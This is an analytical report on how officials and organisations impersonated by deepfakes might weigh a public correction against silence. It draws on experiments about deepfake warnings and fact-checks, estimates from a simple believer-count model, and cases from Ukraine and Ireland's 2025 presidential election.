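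Real officials also have a record that viewers can weigh against the video. People who have known their sheriff for ten years may find a warning more convincing than people who have just read two sentences about John Carter. An obscure official, such as a planning officer, is more like Carter.

Even so, a small part of this effect would matter to an agency that reposts a deepfake. In the second experiment, people who watched the deepfake after a specific warning were 37 percentage points more likely than controls to think Carter guilty. An eighth of that would be 4.6 points, just above the 4.5% break-even share of newcomers in the county example. The sheriff's picture of a forged document is much safer to repost than a stamped video of somebody confessing.

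### An accusation from a fake witness

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, ran two larger experiments with a story that does have a gap (*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, 2026). Each experiment had 1,250 participants in Britain, about 250 per group. Everyone read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run in which a woman was badly hurt. It included statements from a witness, from someone looking after the victim's children, and from a local politician, Christian Whittaker, who complained about the state of the roads. The briefing did not name the driver.

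Most participants then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast saying that she had seen the crash and that Whittaker was driving. Some had first seen a warning, for at least five seconds, that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and its content was therefore likely false. The control group read only the briefing.

The warning partly worked. People who read it thought Whittaker less guilty than people who watched the video without it did, but guiltier than the control group did. This pattern held in both experiments and for every version of the video, and with this many participants it is unlikely to be due to chance. The briefing also weakens the nested fiction objection a little, because it gave participants something besides the video on which to base a judgment. The objection still has some force because Whittaker is fictional.

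The researchers think the deepfake may have kept some of its effect because the warning left a gap in the story, removing the driver the deepfake had supplied without offering another. They find the result slightly surprising, because corrections often remove the effect of false accusations on people's impressions of a person. Participants in those studies usually read a list of unconnected behaviors, whereas participants here read about a single crime that needed a culprit.

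The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a warning works better if people also have a reason to distrust the person in the video. In the first experiment they varied the witness's accent, because earlier research had found that listeners tend to trust foreign accents less. But British participants thought Whittaker guiltier, and the video less likely to be fake, when the witness spoke with an Indian accent than with a British one. The researchers suspect that British listeners notice the flaws in an artificial voice more easily when the accent is familiar. The accent did not significantly change how well the warning worked.

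In the second experiment, a voiceover before the podcast introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. The bad reputation lowered guilt ratings considerably, more than the warning did. The warning helped less when the witness was introduced as a fraudster, probably because those viewers already believed her less. Even among viewers who got both the warning and the bad introduction, the video had about half the effect it had on viewers who heard that she was a doctor and read no warning.

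Oddly, the witness's character still mattered to people who had read the warning. If the video is a deepfake, the woman never said any of it, so her fraud convictions have nothing to do with whether Whittaker was driving. Participants seem to have kept treating her as if she had really made the accusation.

When a deepfake impersonates an official, attacking the person in the video is not an option, because that person is the victim. Spearing and colleagues warn that the tactic could harm people over things they never said. A more useful finding is that the warning had a larger effect when the witness seemed trustworthy. This suggests that warnings help more when a fake impersonates somebody people trust, such as a health official or a police chief. These warnings were also unusually hard to miss, so a small label under a social media video would probably do less.

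### Fact-checks after the video

People usually read a fact-check after they have seen the fake, and it gives reasons instead of a single line of warning. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fact-checks with 2,085 people and several fakes that falsely implicated a politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos substantially worsened attitudes toward the politician, emotions and voting intentions, whether they were made with AI or ordinary editing. A journalistic fact-check then greatly reduced the harm, and in some cases eliminated it.

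Michael Hameleers and three colleagues got a less encouraging result in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). The details come from Petrova (2026), *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. In 2021, the team recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and surveyed them three times in a week. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat, appear to sympathize with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

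Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine videos but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. The drop was largest among people who had supported those politicians. Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video. It made the video even less believable but did not improve the politician's reputation. Other participants read tips on spotting false news before the video, and these had almost no effect.

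The experiments differed in how much people believed the fakes to begin with. A story about a politician taking a bribe is easy to believe, and a fact-check showing that it never happened removes the reason for thinking less of the politician. Hardly anybody needed a fact-check to doubt that Pelosi supported the rioters. Her reputation suffered for some other reason, perhaps just because watching her say it was unpleasant, and more evidence that the video was fake could not undo that. The results for the Pelosi and Buma videos support this explanation fairly directly, because the fact-check affected belief and reputation separately. *Beyond Credibility* similarly reports that a deepfake harmed people's view of a politician even though they rated it low in credibility.

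The confession experiments are evidence against this. Carter's bribe was as believable as any scandal in Dan's study, and about half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still held it against him. But those viewers had read a one-line warning that gave no reasons, and Carter was a stranger to them.

A fact-check's effect may also depend on what it denies. A fact-check can say that a bribe never took place. But the deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma were speeches, and refuting a speech point by point may mostly teach readers that the speaker's claims are wrong, which is a poor defense of someone who never made them. The politician needs a correction that says they never gave the speech and provides evidence.

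Dan also used several fakes, so her result is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one video. Hameleers and colleagues used one in each country, and both had small visual glitches and imitated voices that attentive viewers could have noticed. Together, the two studies suggest that an agency can expect a good fact-check to repair much of the harm from a believable accusation, but less when the fake is so outrageous that most viewers have already recognized it as fake.

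In earlier research, Thorson called this sort of damage a "belief echo" after finding, in three experiments, that negative information about a politician continued to shape people's attitudes even when they knew it was false. The echo appeared even when the correction came immediately. Thorson's results suggest that it can arise automatically or through deliberate reasoning. For example, someone might reason that nobody would bother to make up a bribery story about an honest politician.

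### Do deepfakes persuade more than text?

Dan found that fake videos damaged the politician and text-only fakes did not, but other researchers have mostly found a smaller difference or none. Barari, Lucas and Munger made deepfakes of political scandals with a professional actor and found that people believed them about as often as the same misinformation in text or audio (*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, 2025). The deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative sample and changed attitudes toward the politician about as much as other fake news did (WashU, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*). Murphy, Ching and colleagues asked a first-year undergraduate to make deepfakes of Irish politicians with easily available tools, and showed them to 443 people (*An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, 2025). Of the participants,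 6% falsely remembered the event after reading about it in text, 14% after an ordinary audio or video deepfake, and 25% after a better one that the student had made with a paid service (Hedrih, *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, 2025). The paid-service deepfake cut participants' willingness to vote for Simon Harris by 23% and the audio version cut it by 31%, but the deepfakes of Mary Lou McDonald didn't affect their willingness to vote for her. Hameleers and van der Meer found that Americans rated text, AI-generated images and video as equally credible when the subject was the missing flight MH370, but rated video as more credible when it was the Russian invasion of Ukraine (*Beyond textual disinformation*, 2026). Those videos were real footage out of context. Overall, video doesn't seem to have a reliable advantage over text, although the paid-service result suggests that quality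 matters, and current tools are better than anything these researchers used.

### How long the effects last

In the experiments on Pelosi and Buma, the damage had largely faded by the end of the week, with or without a fact-check. But among the American participants, watching the video a second time made the damage worse without making the video more believable. A deepfake that keeps appearing in people's feeds may therefore do harm for longer than one they see only once.

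The effects of corrections also fade, and the two experiments in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* measured how quickly. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact-check with accuracy prompts* describes what participants saw. In one experiment, they read real claims about politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley, some true and some false, along with PolitiFact's verdicts. The researchers asked how much they believed the claims right away and again two weeks later. The other experiment corrected the misleading claims that Kamala Harris wanted to defund the police and that Donald Trump was planning to cut Medicare. The researchers varied the delay before asking again and sent some participants reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate.

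The effect of the fact-checks weakened after about five to seven days, but people who got the reminders held on to the correction for up to two weeks. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from Yonsei University, where one of the researchers works, explains that people may still remember the correction even when it is no longer at the front of their minds. A short reminder brings it back without repeating the whole fact-check.

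This could matter for notices like the one in Mississippi, where the Department of Public Safety issued its warning about a month before the supposed restrictions were to begin. If the warning fades as quickly as the fact-checks did, much of its effect will be gone by the time people decide whether to light a bonfire. A reminder in the last week of December would help, but naming the restrictions would introduce them to people who hadn't heard of them. A reminder that only points to official channels avoids this, though it may be too vague to bring the earlier warning to mind.

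Fading corrections may be a smaller problem for a new fake than for a familiar political claim. Many of the Americans in the experiment had probably already heard the claim that Trump would cut Medicare, so they could drift back to what they thought before. Most residents had no opinion about a bonfire ban until the forgery appeared. If they forget both the forgery and the warning, they again have no reason to think there is a ban, much like the newcomers in Ecker and colleagues' experiments after a week. The two experiments on fact-checks and reminders also found no lasting belief echoes. The danger is that people see the fake again after they have forgotten the warning.

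Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Fooling the Mind Twice*. They asked 110 people to watch 40 videos, half of them deepfakes, and say whether each was real or fake. Participants learned the correct answer after each response, then watched the same videos again in a different order. The researchers repeated the procedure with 40 videos from another collection.

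Accuracy rose the second time, from 63.3% to 68.0% on one set of videos and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other. Almost all of the improvement came from recognizing more of the deepfakes. But participants still mistook 39% of the deepfakes in each set for real videos, although they had read the right answers the first time. About a fifth of the judgments that were correct at first were wrong on the second viewing. Participants were also overconfident, rating their confidence at 78% on average after the first set, when only 66% of their answers had been right.

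The experiment measured whether people could recognize a deepfake, not whether they believed what the person in it said or thought less of that person. Keeping track of 40 verdicts is also much harder than remembering that one video of the local sheriff is fake. Participants who forgot a verdict could only guess from the video, and might have done better if they had been given a reason it was fake, such as "the sheriff was in the hospital that day". But people do see many videos a day, often with only a one-word label. When a clip turns up again without its label, a fair number of viewers who once knew it was fake will probably believe it is real.

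## When should the impersonated body speak, and when should it stay silent?

A sheriff who exposes a deepfake of the local police chief may do more harm than good. A warning removes only part of the video's influence, and it also reaches people who had never seen the video. But if the sheriff stays silent, people who have seen it go on believing it. Whether speaking or silence does more harm depends mostly on how many people first learn of the fake from the correction for each person who already knew about it, and on whether the correction shows them the clip.

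### The case for silence

Researchers developed the idea of "strategic silence", or deciding not to publicize something, mainly for journalists. In 2018 the media scholar Whitney Phillips published *The Oxygen of Amplification*, a report based on interviews with dozens of reporters about their coverage of far-right extremists and online trolls. She concluded that even critical coverage had often given these groups the publicity they wanted. She advised reporters to wait until a story reaches a tipping point, when it has spread beyond the community where it started. Before that, an article debunking a hoax mostly reaches people who would never have seen the hoax otherwise.

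The first community is often the hardest to persuade. Open Forum's *You can't handle the truth* (2026) describes Alice Marwick's research on the spread of fake news in the 2016 US presidential election. One woman told Marwick that she had repeatedly debunked false stories about Hillary Clinton for her mother. Her mother finally answered that she didn't care whether they were false, because she hated Clinton and wanted everyone to know it. If most people sharing a fake feel this way, a correction will change few of their minds but reach many people elsewhere who hadn't seen the fake.

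Social media makes the problem worse because ranking algorithms promote whatever gets a reaction, including mockery. In *From Margins to Mainstream*, written for the health policy organization KFF, Yilma and Luther (2025) give the example of an AI-generated video promoting "medbeds", an imaginary technology that supposedly cures all diseases. President Trump briefly shared the video on Truth Social before deleting it. ABC, CNN, MSNBC and Forbes debunked it, but their coverage introduced the idea to new audiences. Yilma and Luther worry that some of these people will reject medbeds but still accept the broader idea that powerful institutions are hiding cures.

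Officials and organizations can also answer only so many fakes. Detector Media (2026), a Ukrainian organization that monitors Russian propaganda, documented 13 disinformation campaigns in the week of August 12 to 18, 2026. One included a fake BBC video report, and another used AI-generated images of signs in Warsaw taxis banning the Ukrainian language. A government that denied each of these on its main channels would issue nearly two denials a day and regularly expose its own followers to Russian stories.

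Phillips's argument applies less well to an impersonated official than to a reporter. A newspaper that ignores a hoax leaves it for others to address, but no one else can speak for the governor's office on whether the governor signed an advisory.

### The case for speaking early

People who see an alarming notice often look it up, and if the official it names has said nothing, they may find only the notice and posts repeating it, a gap known as an information void. In a series of experiments published in *Nature* in 2024, Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked people to search online to check false news articles and found that searching made them more likely to believe the articles. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality results. Even a one-line statement on an official website gives people who search something better to find, and it adds little exposure because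 most of the people who find it are already looking.

An agency also can't count on platforms to act in its place. The korabelov.info article *"Draft-dodgers" and "people-hunters"* covers a Ukrainian study of online material about mobilization between February 1 and March 15, 2026. At least 159 channels and pages on five platforms had been reported to the platforms for blocking, but only 29 pages and three posts were gone when the researchers prepared the study. Labeling is patchy too. NewsGuard, which rates news sites and tracks false claims, examined posts on Meta's platforms that spread 30 Russian, Chinese and Iranian disinformation narratives. Meta's fact-checking program, which the company was about to end in the United States, had tagged only 14% of the posts as false.

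Sometimes a fake will do its harm before anyone can measure its reach. On March 16, 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers broke into a broadcast on the television channel Ukraine 24. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), they changed the news ticker so that President Zelensky appeared to urge Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. A deepfake of him telling soldiers to surrender appeared the same day. The deepfake ran for about a minute, and Michigan Public (2022) reported that hackers had also put it on a Ukrainian news website. Zelensky quickly filmed a short video dismissing the messages as a childish provocation.

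Zelensky was clearly right not to wait for a tipping point. A few soldiers acting on the fake order to surrender could have died or lost a position, and the video had aired on national television. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats, told Fortune (2022), "The deepfake wasn't convincing, and he could reply fast." Both helped, so the case doesn't show how well a fast reply would have worked against a better fake. Ukrainian officials had also been warning people for weeks to expect manipulated videos.

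Ordinary fraud can be just as urgent. In August 2026, anonymous local Telegram channels in Ukraine advertised a giveaway supposedly run by the supermarket chain ATB, offering a monthly food basket, 1.5 kilograms of children's sweets and a 1,000-hryvnia gift certificate. Detector Media noted that the posts claimed only a few packages remained. Whether or not AI produced them, a company has little time to see whether posts that urge people to hurry will fade by themselves.

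Impersonated newsrooms tend to speak up quickly. The New Voice of Ukraine (2026), a news outlet, discovered a clone of its website on September 24 and told its readers the next day. The clone combined genuine articles captured on September 23 with one the newsroom had never published. A news outlet probably has more reason to hurry than most organizations, because readers who land on the clone have no obvious reason to doubt it, and each further fake article would carry the outlet's name.

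### What the guidance advises

The 2011 edition of the *Debunking Handbook* warned against repeating myths. The 2020 edition, by a team of 22 researchers, tells communicators not to hold back a correction for fear that it will backfire. But it also advises against correcting a myth that is neither spreading widely nor likely to cause harm, such as the obscure idea that earwax can dissolve concrete. It adds that a correction has to discuss the subject the myth's inventor chose, so even a successful one gives up some control of the conversation.

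The British government's RESIST toolkit, which its communication service wrote for public bodies, puts more emphasis on sorting false stories by priority. Officials estimate how far a story is likely to spread, from almost no interest to circulation among like-minded people, trending online, minor news coverage or headline news. They combine this with the harm it could do to the public or to the government's work, and rate its priority as high, medium or low. High-priority stories call for an immediate response, while for low-priority ones staff mostly keep watching and prepare what they would say if the story spread.

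Yilma and Luther give similar advice to health communicators. They recommend prebunking for low- and medium-risk claims, and debunking when a claim seems to have reached many people who are unsure what to believe, a group they call "the muddled middle". They warn that speaking too early and leaving a claim unchecked both have drawbacks.

The guidance is consistent that small, harmless fakes don't need a public answer and that large or dangerous ones do. It is less useful for the cases in between, because it gives no way to weigh the people a correction would help against those it would expose to the fake. None of it was written mainly for deepfakes, where showing the clip in a correction is very different from only describing it.

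### Counting believers

With measured numbers, the formula for the sheriff's post, Nq − Sd, becomes a rough test. As far as belief is concerned, a correction is worth making if its benefit to people who have already seen the fake (Sd) is larger than its harm to newcomers (Nq).

Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments on the invented official John Carter give a rough estimate of both the benefit and the harm of a correction. Among viewers who read no warning, 86.5% judged Carter guilty, compared with 47.1% of those who read the specific warning and 10.4% of those who watched the muffled version. We can take these groups to represent, respectively, people who have seen a fake without a correction, people who have seen it with one, and people who have never seen it. On that assumption, a correction lowers belief among people who have seen the fake by 39.4 percentage points, and a correction that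 replays the clip raises belief among newcomers by 36.7 points. These figures are only illustrative, for reasons given below.

Suppose a correction replays the clip and reaches 30,000 people who saw the fake and 300,000 who didn't. About 11,800 fewer people in the first group would believe the fake (30,000 × 0.394), but about 110,000 more in the second group would (300,000 × 0.367), so the body would have done much better to stay silent.

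Replaying the clip does more good than harm only if the audience has fewer than about 1.07 newcomers for each person already exposed (39.4 ÷ 36.7). The fake must therefore already have reached about half the audience, and hardly any public announcement would meet that condition.

A text correction does far better. Fact-checks of obscure written claims did not, on average, make newcomers believe them, so we will assume that the text adds no belief by itself. The remaining risk is that the correction makes newcomers curious enough to look for the clip. Those who watch it would be in nearly the same position as Clark and Lewandowsky's warned viewers, and their belief would rise by 36.7 points.

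| Correction reaching 30,000 exposed people and 300,000 newcomers | Believers lost | Believers gained | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays the clip | 11,800 | 110,100 | 98,300 more |
| Text only, no newcomers look for the clip | 11,800 | 0 | 11,800 fewer |
| Text only, 5% of newcomers watch the clip | 11,800 | 5,500 | 6,300 fewer |
| Text only, 20% of newcomers watch the clip | 11,800 | 22,000 | 10,200 more |

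The text correction is the better choice as long as fewer than about 11% of newcomers go on to watch the clip. That share is the number an agency would most like to know, but it has the least evidence behind it. It probably depends on the fake. Few people will look for a forged notice about trail rides, but more would probably look for a video of a minister in a hotel room. An agency could get a rough idea by comparing searches for the official's name plus words like "video" before and after a notice, although some of those searches would come from people who had heard about the clip elsewhere.

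The benefit also depends on the assumption that the text alone convinces no one. If it convinced 4% of newcomers, that would be 12,000 people, enough to cancel the benefit. An official whom much of the audience distrusts should take this risk seriously, because the denials that backfired in the experiments by Prike and colleagues came from people with something to protect.

### How far to trust the numbers

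The biggest weakness is that Clark and Lewandowsky's warning came before the video. That matches the situation of newcomers, who would read the correction before or while watching the clip, but the 30,000 people who saw the fake earlier have already formed an opinion. A correction might move them less than 39.4 points because they have had time to get used to the idea, or more if it gives good reasons, as the fact-checks in Dan's experiment did. If the true fall were half as large, a replay would break even at 0.54 newcomers per exposed person, and a text correction would break even if only about 5% of newcomers watched the clip. If the correction removed all of the video's influence, the figures would be 2.07 and about 21%.

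This uncertainty makes no difference for the replay in the example. Even if the correction convinced all 30,000, it would leave more people believing the fake than before, because it would create 110,000 new believers.

The estimate for newcomers could be wrong too, because the 47.1% came from such a small group that the true share might be as low as 30%. Even at 30%, replaying the clip would add about 59,000 believers and remove about 17,000. A more serious doubt is whether people treat a real official as they treated Carter, who may have seemed like a character in a story. With ten newcomers for every exposed person, and the same fall in belief among the exposed, replaying the clip would add more believers than it removed unless real newcomers were about nine times harder to influence than the participants. That's possible for a well-known and well-liked sheriff.

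Like the sheriff's, this calculation also ignores the newcomers who would have seen the fake anyway. Even a correction that shows the clip helps them. In the example, replaying the clip would break even if about 43% of the 300,000 newcomers, or 129,000 people, would have seen it anyway. It has reached 30,000 so far, so it would have to grow more than fivefold among these people. The benefit of a text correction also rises if the clip spreads. It would double if a tenth of the newcomers were going to see the clip and the warning worked on them as it did in the laboratory. But people forget warnings, so the added benefit shrinks if the clip takes weeks to reach them.

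Finally, the calculation gives every believer the same weight. Zelensky's reply in 2022 traveled around the world and must have introduced millions of people to a deepfake they would not otherwise have seen. But hardly any of them could have surrendered to the Russian army, and the soldiers who could have mattered far more.

### Two Ukrainian lawmakers

In August 2026 pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes in which two Ukrainian members of parliament appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Euromaidan Press reported more than 915,000 views for one AI-generated video, posted in May by the Facebook page Soldatska Pravda, in which an invented soldier says he hasn't been home for two years. Maitland and Lee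 (2025), writing for NewsGuard, note that false claims from the Russian operation Storm-1516 often reach millions of views.

Views also overstate the number of people who matter. Some viewers watch twice, some accounts may be automated, and many readers of a pro-Kremlin channel may be Russians or people who already wanted Ukraine to surrender. Even if the 130,000 views came from 100,000 Ukrainians and a correction reached half of them, it would leave only about 19,700 fewer believers, based on the laboratory figures. A correction that showed the clips would then do more harm than good if it reached more than about 54,000 people who had not seen them. An item on the national news would reach many times that number.

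A text denial that reached a million people new to the clips would still do more good than harm if fewer than about 5% of them went to find the clips. At five million people, the limit falls to about 1%. So the lawmakers had good reason to post short written denials where their own followers and constituents would see them, and weaker reason to ask for national coverage, at least while the clips stayed on the Telegram channels where they began.

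The laboratory figures may exaggerate how many people these fakes convinced. The Carter video looks like a secret caught on camera, including the abrupt start and stop that Clark and Lewandowsky describe in *Seeing is Believing*. A lawmaker's call for surrender, however, is a public appeal that voters can compare with the lawmaker's other statements about the war. Ukrainians have also had years of experience with Russian fakes.

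On the other hand, the politics of that month made the fakes more dangerous. Zelensky had fired his popular defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, which set off street protests, and Fedorov later called for wartime elections. *Russian disinformation tests its Ukraine election playbook* (Fornusek, 2026) describes how fakes used these tensions. One video with the logo of the Ukrainian news agency Unian cited an invented Reuters article claiming that Zelensky had plotted to assassinate Fedorov. Several sources falsely claimed that the election had already been set for December 1. The political scientist Alyona Hurkivska told Fornusek that the aim was less to convince people of any one claim than to undermine trust in politicians and institutions. If she is right, counting the people who believe the lawmakers called for surrender misses some of the damage from the fakes, as well as some of the damage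 that a stream of official denials could do by making the country's politics look full of plots and forgeries.

Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, seems to set a low bar for speaking. LB.ua's *У мережі поширили дипфейк від українського військового який нібито планує здійснити СЗЧ* (2026) reported on August 17 that the center had identified a deepfake of a supposed soldier in the 5th Assault Brigade announcing that he planned to leave his unit without permission. This was a single video of a man with no public profile, but videos of demoralized soldiers had been circulating for months, so many Ukrainians who heard about this one had probably already seen others like it. When a fake repeats a familiar type, people who first hear of it from a correction learn less that is new, and the correction may help them recognize the next one.

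### Fakes that return

A body that decides to wait is counting on the fake to fade and not return. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, studied about 2 million tweets on 123 fact-checked stories to find out which ones reappeared. They compared several statistical models, including one in which false stories reappeared more often, one in which ambiguous stories did, and one that combined the two effects.

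The model that combined ambiguity and falsehood fitted best and, given the data, was about 14 times as likely as a model with neither effect. The evidence was much stronger for an effect of ambiguity than for an effect of falsehood. The ambiguity model was 6.6 times as likely as the falsehood model, and its effect held up in further checks, while the effect of falsehood was less stable. But even the best model explained less than 7% of the variation, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular fake will return.

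The ambiguity result gives an impersonated body a modest reason to deny a fake early. Until the governor's office says something, a fake advisory remains ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know the office's usual format, and a plain statement that the office didn't issue it removes that ambiguity. But Kauk and colleagues did not test this. All 123 stories had been fact-checked, so the study can't show whether fact-checking a story makes it more or less likely to come back.

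When a fake returns, the impersonated body has to reassess whether to respond, using current figures. People who saw it the first time may have forgotten the correction, and the second wave may reach a different community. An agency that stayed silent the first time should keep its draft statement and its evidence, such as the official's diary for the day of the supposed speech, because it may not have time to assemble them again.

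### Four questions

An agency deciding whether to respond needs to know how many people have seen the fake and who they are. View counts give an upper limit on the number. Calls to the agency, like those that Louisiana's attorney general received, are better evidence. If they come from all over the state, the fake has probably spread beyond its first community. If they all come from one town, the agency can concentrate its correction there, so that it reaches more people who have seen the fake for each person who hasn't.

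Whether to speak depends partly on how fast the fake is spreading, and measuring that takes at least two counts of views, a few hours apart. Private messages are harder to track and can spread very quickly. Open Forum repeats a BBC calculation from 2020 in which one message to a WhatsApp group of 20 people reaches more than 3 million, if each member passes it on to another 20 and this happens five times. Real chains rarely grow this fast, because people's groups overlap and most members forward nothing. A jump from one type of sharer to another may be a better signal than the number of views. In August 2025, AI-generated images of British officers "captured" in Ukraine looked like crude cartoons, but DW's *Fake claim of UK officers 'captured' in Ukraine* (2025) reported that former British lawmakers were repeating the story in the same week that it spread online. Once people with their own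 audiences repeat a fake, it is no longer sensible to wait for it to die out.

An agency deciding whether to speak should consider how much harm the fake would do if people believed it, and whether they could undo that harm later. A resident who cancels a bonfire by mistake can hold another one, but someone who types a bank account number into a fraudulent website, or a voter who stays at home on election day, can't easily reverse the decision. When the harm is hard to reverse, the agency should speak even if few people have seen the fake, and should say first what not to do. When the harm is slow, as with a smear against a little-known planning officer, taking a day to measure the fake's reach is much less risky.

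If several newsrooms are already preparing stories, people who haven't heard of the fake will hear about it anyway, and if the agency stays silent, they will hear about it without a denial. Drew Altman, KFF's president, similarly thinks reporters probably have no choice but to cover politicians' falsehoods, although they can choose how. The agency can influence that choice by giving reporters a written denial and evidence to use in place of the clip, but some may still share the clip. In 2022 Shayan Sardarizadeh, a BBC journalist, wrote that on principle he never posts or links to fake content, then shared the Zelensky deepfake because another journalist had labeled it.

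When only one reporter calls about a clip with 200 views, the agency can tell the reporter that the clip is fake and that hardly anyone has seen it, and say nothing more. Phillips was writing for reporters in this position, and this one may well decide that there is no story.

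## What can be done without a public statement?

An agency that says nothing in public can still ask a platform to take the fake down, help volunteers attach a correction to the post, or contact the people who received it. These responses mostly reach people who are already looking at the fake, or stop others from seeing it, so they expose few new people to it. The main problem is speed, because a post usually gets most of its attention within hours.

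### The fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly

Three days before Ireland's presidential election of October 24, 2025, a fake bulletin imitating the national broadcaster, RTÉ, spread on Facebook. The leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, was taking part in the final television debate that evening. According to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*, an AI version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Connolly had withdrawn, and a deepfake of Connolly confirmed it. A fake political correspondent added that the election was canceled. The account was called RTÉ News AI, but even Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the government on AI, checked other news sites before he noticed the name.

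The clip stayed up for almost 12 hours and received nearly 200 shares, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). The article reports that Meta removed the account on Wednesday after the Irish Independent contacted the company. RTÉ dates the removal to Tuesday, but Wednesday seems more likely, since a clip that appeared on Tuesday evening and lasted almost 12 hours would have come down the next morning. The view count is also uncertain. The Irish Times gives almost 30,000, while The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* gives more than 160,000 on Facebook alone.

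RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* reports that Art O'Leary, the head of the Electoral Commission, later told a parliamentary committee that his staff caught the clip "within minutes". RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake* says the commission immediately asked the platforms for an urgent review, using channels it had agreed with them beforehand. If these accounts and The Irish Times are right, most of the 12 hours passed after the commission found the clip.

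Copies also remained elsewhere after the clip was removed from Facebook. On Wednesday, YouTube closed a channel with the same videos, some of which had been up for more than a month with only hundreds of views. X kept the clip up and said it would label it as manipulated media. Connolly said in a statement on Wednesday that she was "absolutely still a candidate", and she won easily on Friday. The result doesn't measure how many people believed the fake, but some people who commented on it apparently did.

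### Getting a fake taken down

Meta removed the account under its rule against impersonating people, brands, businesses or organizations, and YouTube closed the channel for impersonating another channel. An impersonated organization should therefore report the account as well as the clip, and cite the impersonation rule. The broadcaster can do the same, since the fake used its name too.

Showing that a post is false is often not enough to make a platform act. Around the same election, EDMO Ireland, part of a European network that monitors disinformation, flagged 177 items to platforms that had volunteered to review such reports quickly but had no obligation to act on them (O’Brien and Culloty, 2026, *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*).

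| Type of item | Flagged | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content, mostly photos of ballots | 49 | 49 |
| AI-generated election content | 26 | 13 |
| Other election disinformation | 85 | 13 |

YouTube acted on eight of the nine AI-generated items it received and TikTok on five of ten. Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn received the other seven and acted on none. YouTube mostly added a label, which disappears if someone downloads and reposts the video. On average, TikTok took six hours to respond, Meta eight and LinkedIn 20, though many items stayed up for days.

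One of the rejected reports concerned a made-up quotation, shared on Facebook, in which a High Court judge questioned whether the nomination process was constitutional. The Courts Service said the judge had never said this. EDMO Ireland sent Meta six posts containing versions of the claim, along with a fact-check by The Journal, Meta's fact-checking partner in Ireland. Meta left the posts up, saying they did not break its rules.

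The law probably explains why efforts to remove the ballot photos were so much more successful. Irish law forbids people to share how they voted before the polls close, so a platform can identify an illegal photo by looking at it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to reduce risks to elections, but does not ban particular false posts. The Irish media regulator told the parliamentary committee that its role was to judge whether platforms had acted properly, not to ask them to take the clip down. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake ‘highlights gap in law’* (2025), an intellectual property expert warned that existing law does not fully protect people from misleading fakes.

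In the United States, the Take It Down Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. An official can use it against a fake sex video, but not against a forged advisory in a governor's name. State laws on election deepfakes, like the one Mississippi's attorney general cited in the Colom case, target whoever published the fake, so they help little when the publisher is unknown. In India, platforms have had three hours since February 2026, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court or government order.

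Likeness detection may help find the fake. YouTube opened such a tool to its paid creators in October 2025 and began a pilot for officials, political candidates and journalists in March 2026. A person who signs up provides an identity document and a short video of their face. The tool searches uploads for matches, and the person can ask YouTube to remove any fakes. YouTube decides whether to remove them, allowing for parody and satire. Had the tool been available to Connolly or Ní Bheoláin in September 2025, it might have found the fake RTÉ channel while its videos still had only hundreds of views. But it covers only YouTube, and because it compares faces, it would miss a forged letter or a cloned voice over a still photograph.

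### Corrections on the post itself

A note attached to a post reaches only people who see the post, so it can be as specific as necessary. X's Community Notes is the best-studied system. Volunteers write short notes with sources, other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm determines which ones the public sees. X displays a note only if it reaches the status "Currently Rated Helpful", which requires agreement between people who have usually disagreed in the past (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026). Most notes stay hidden with the status "Needs More Ratings".

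X's researchers published the basic method in 2022. The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is the average of all ratings and i_u measures how generously the user rates notes. The algorithm uses past ratings to infer f_u and f_n, the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The remaining term, i_n, measures the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and the original version displayed a note if i_n was at least 0.40. If only left-leaning users like a note, f_u f_n accounts for their high ratings and i_n stays low. A note saying that a governor's office never issued an advisory should have a better chance of being displayed, because people who disagree about the governor can still check it.

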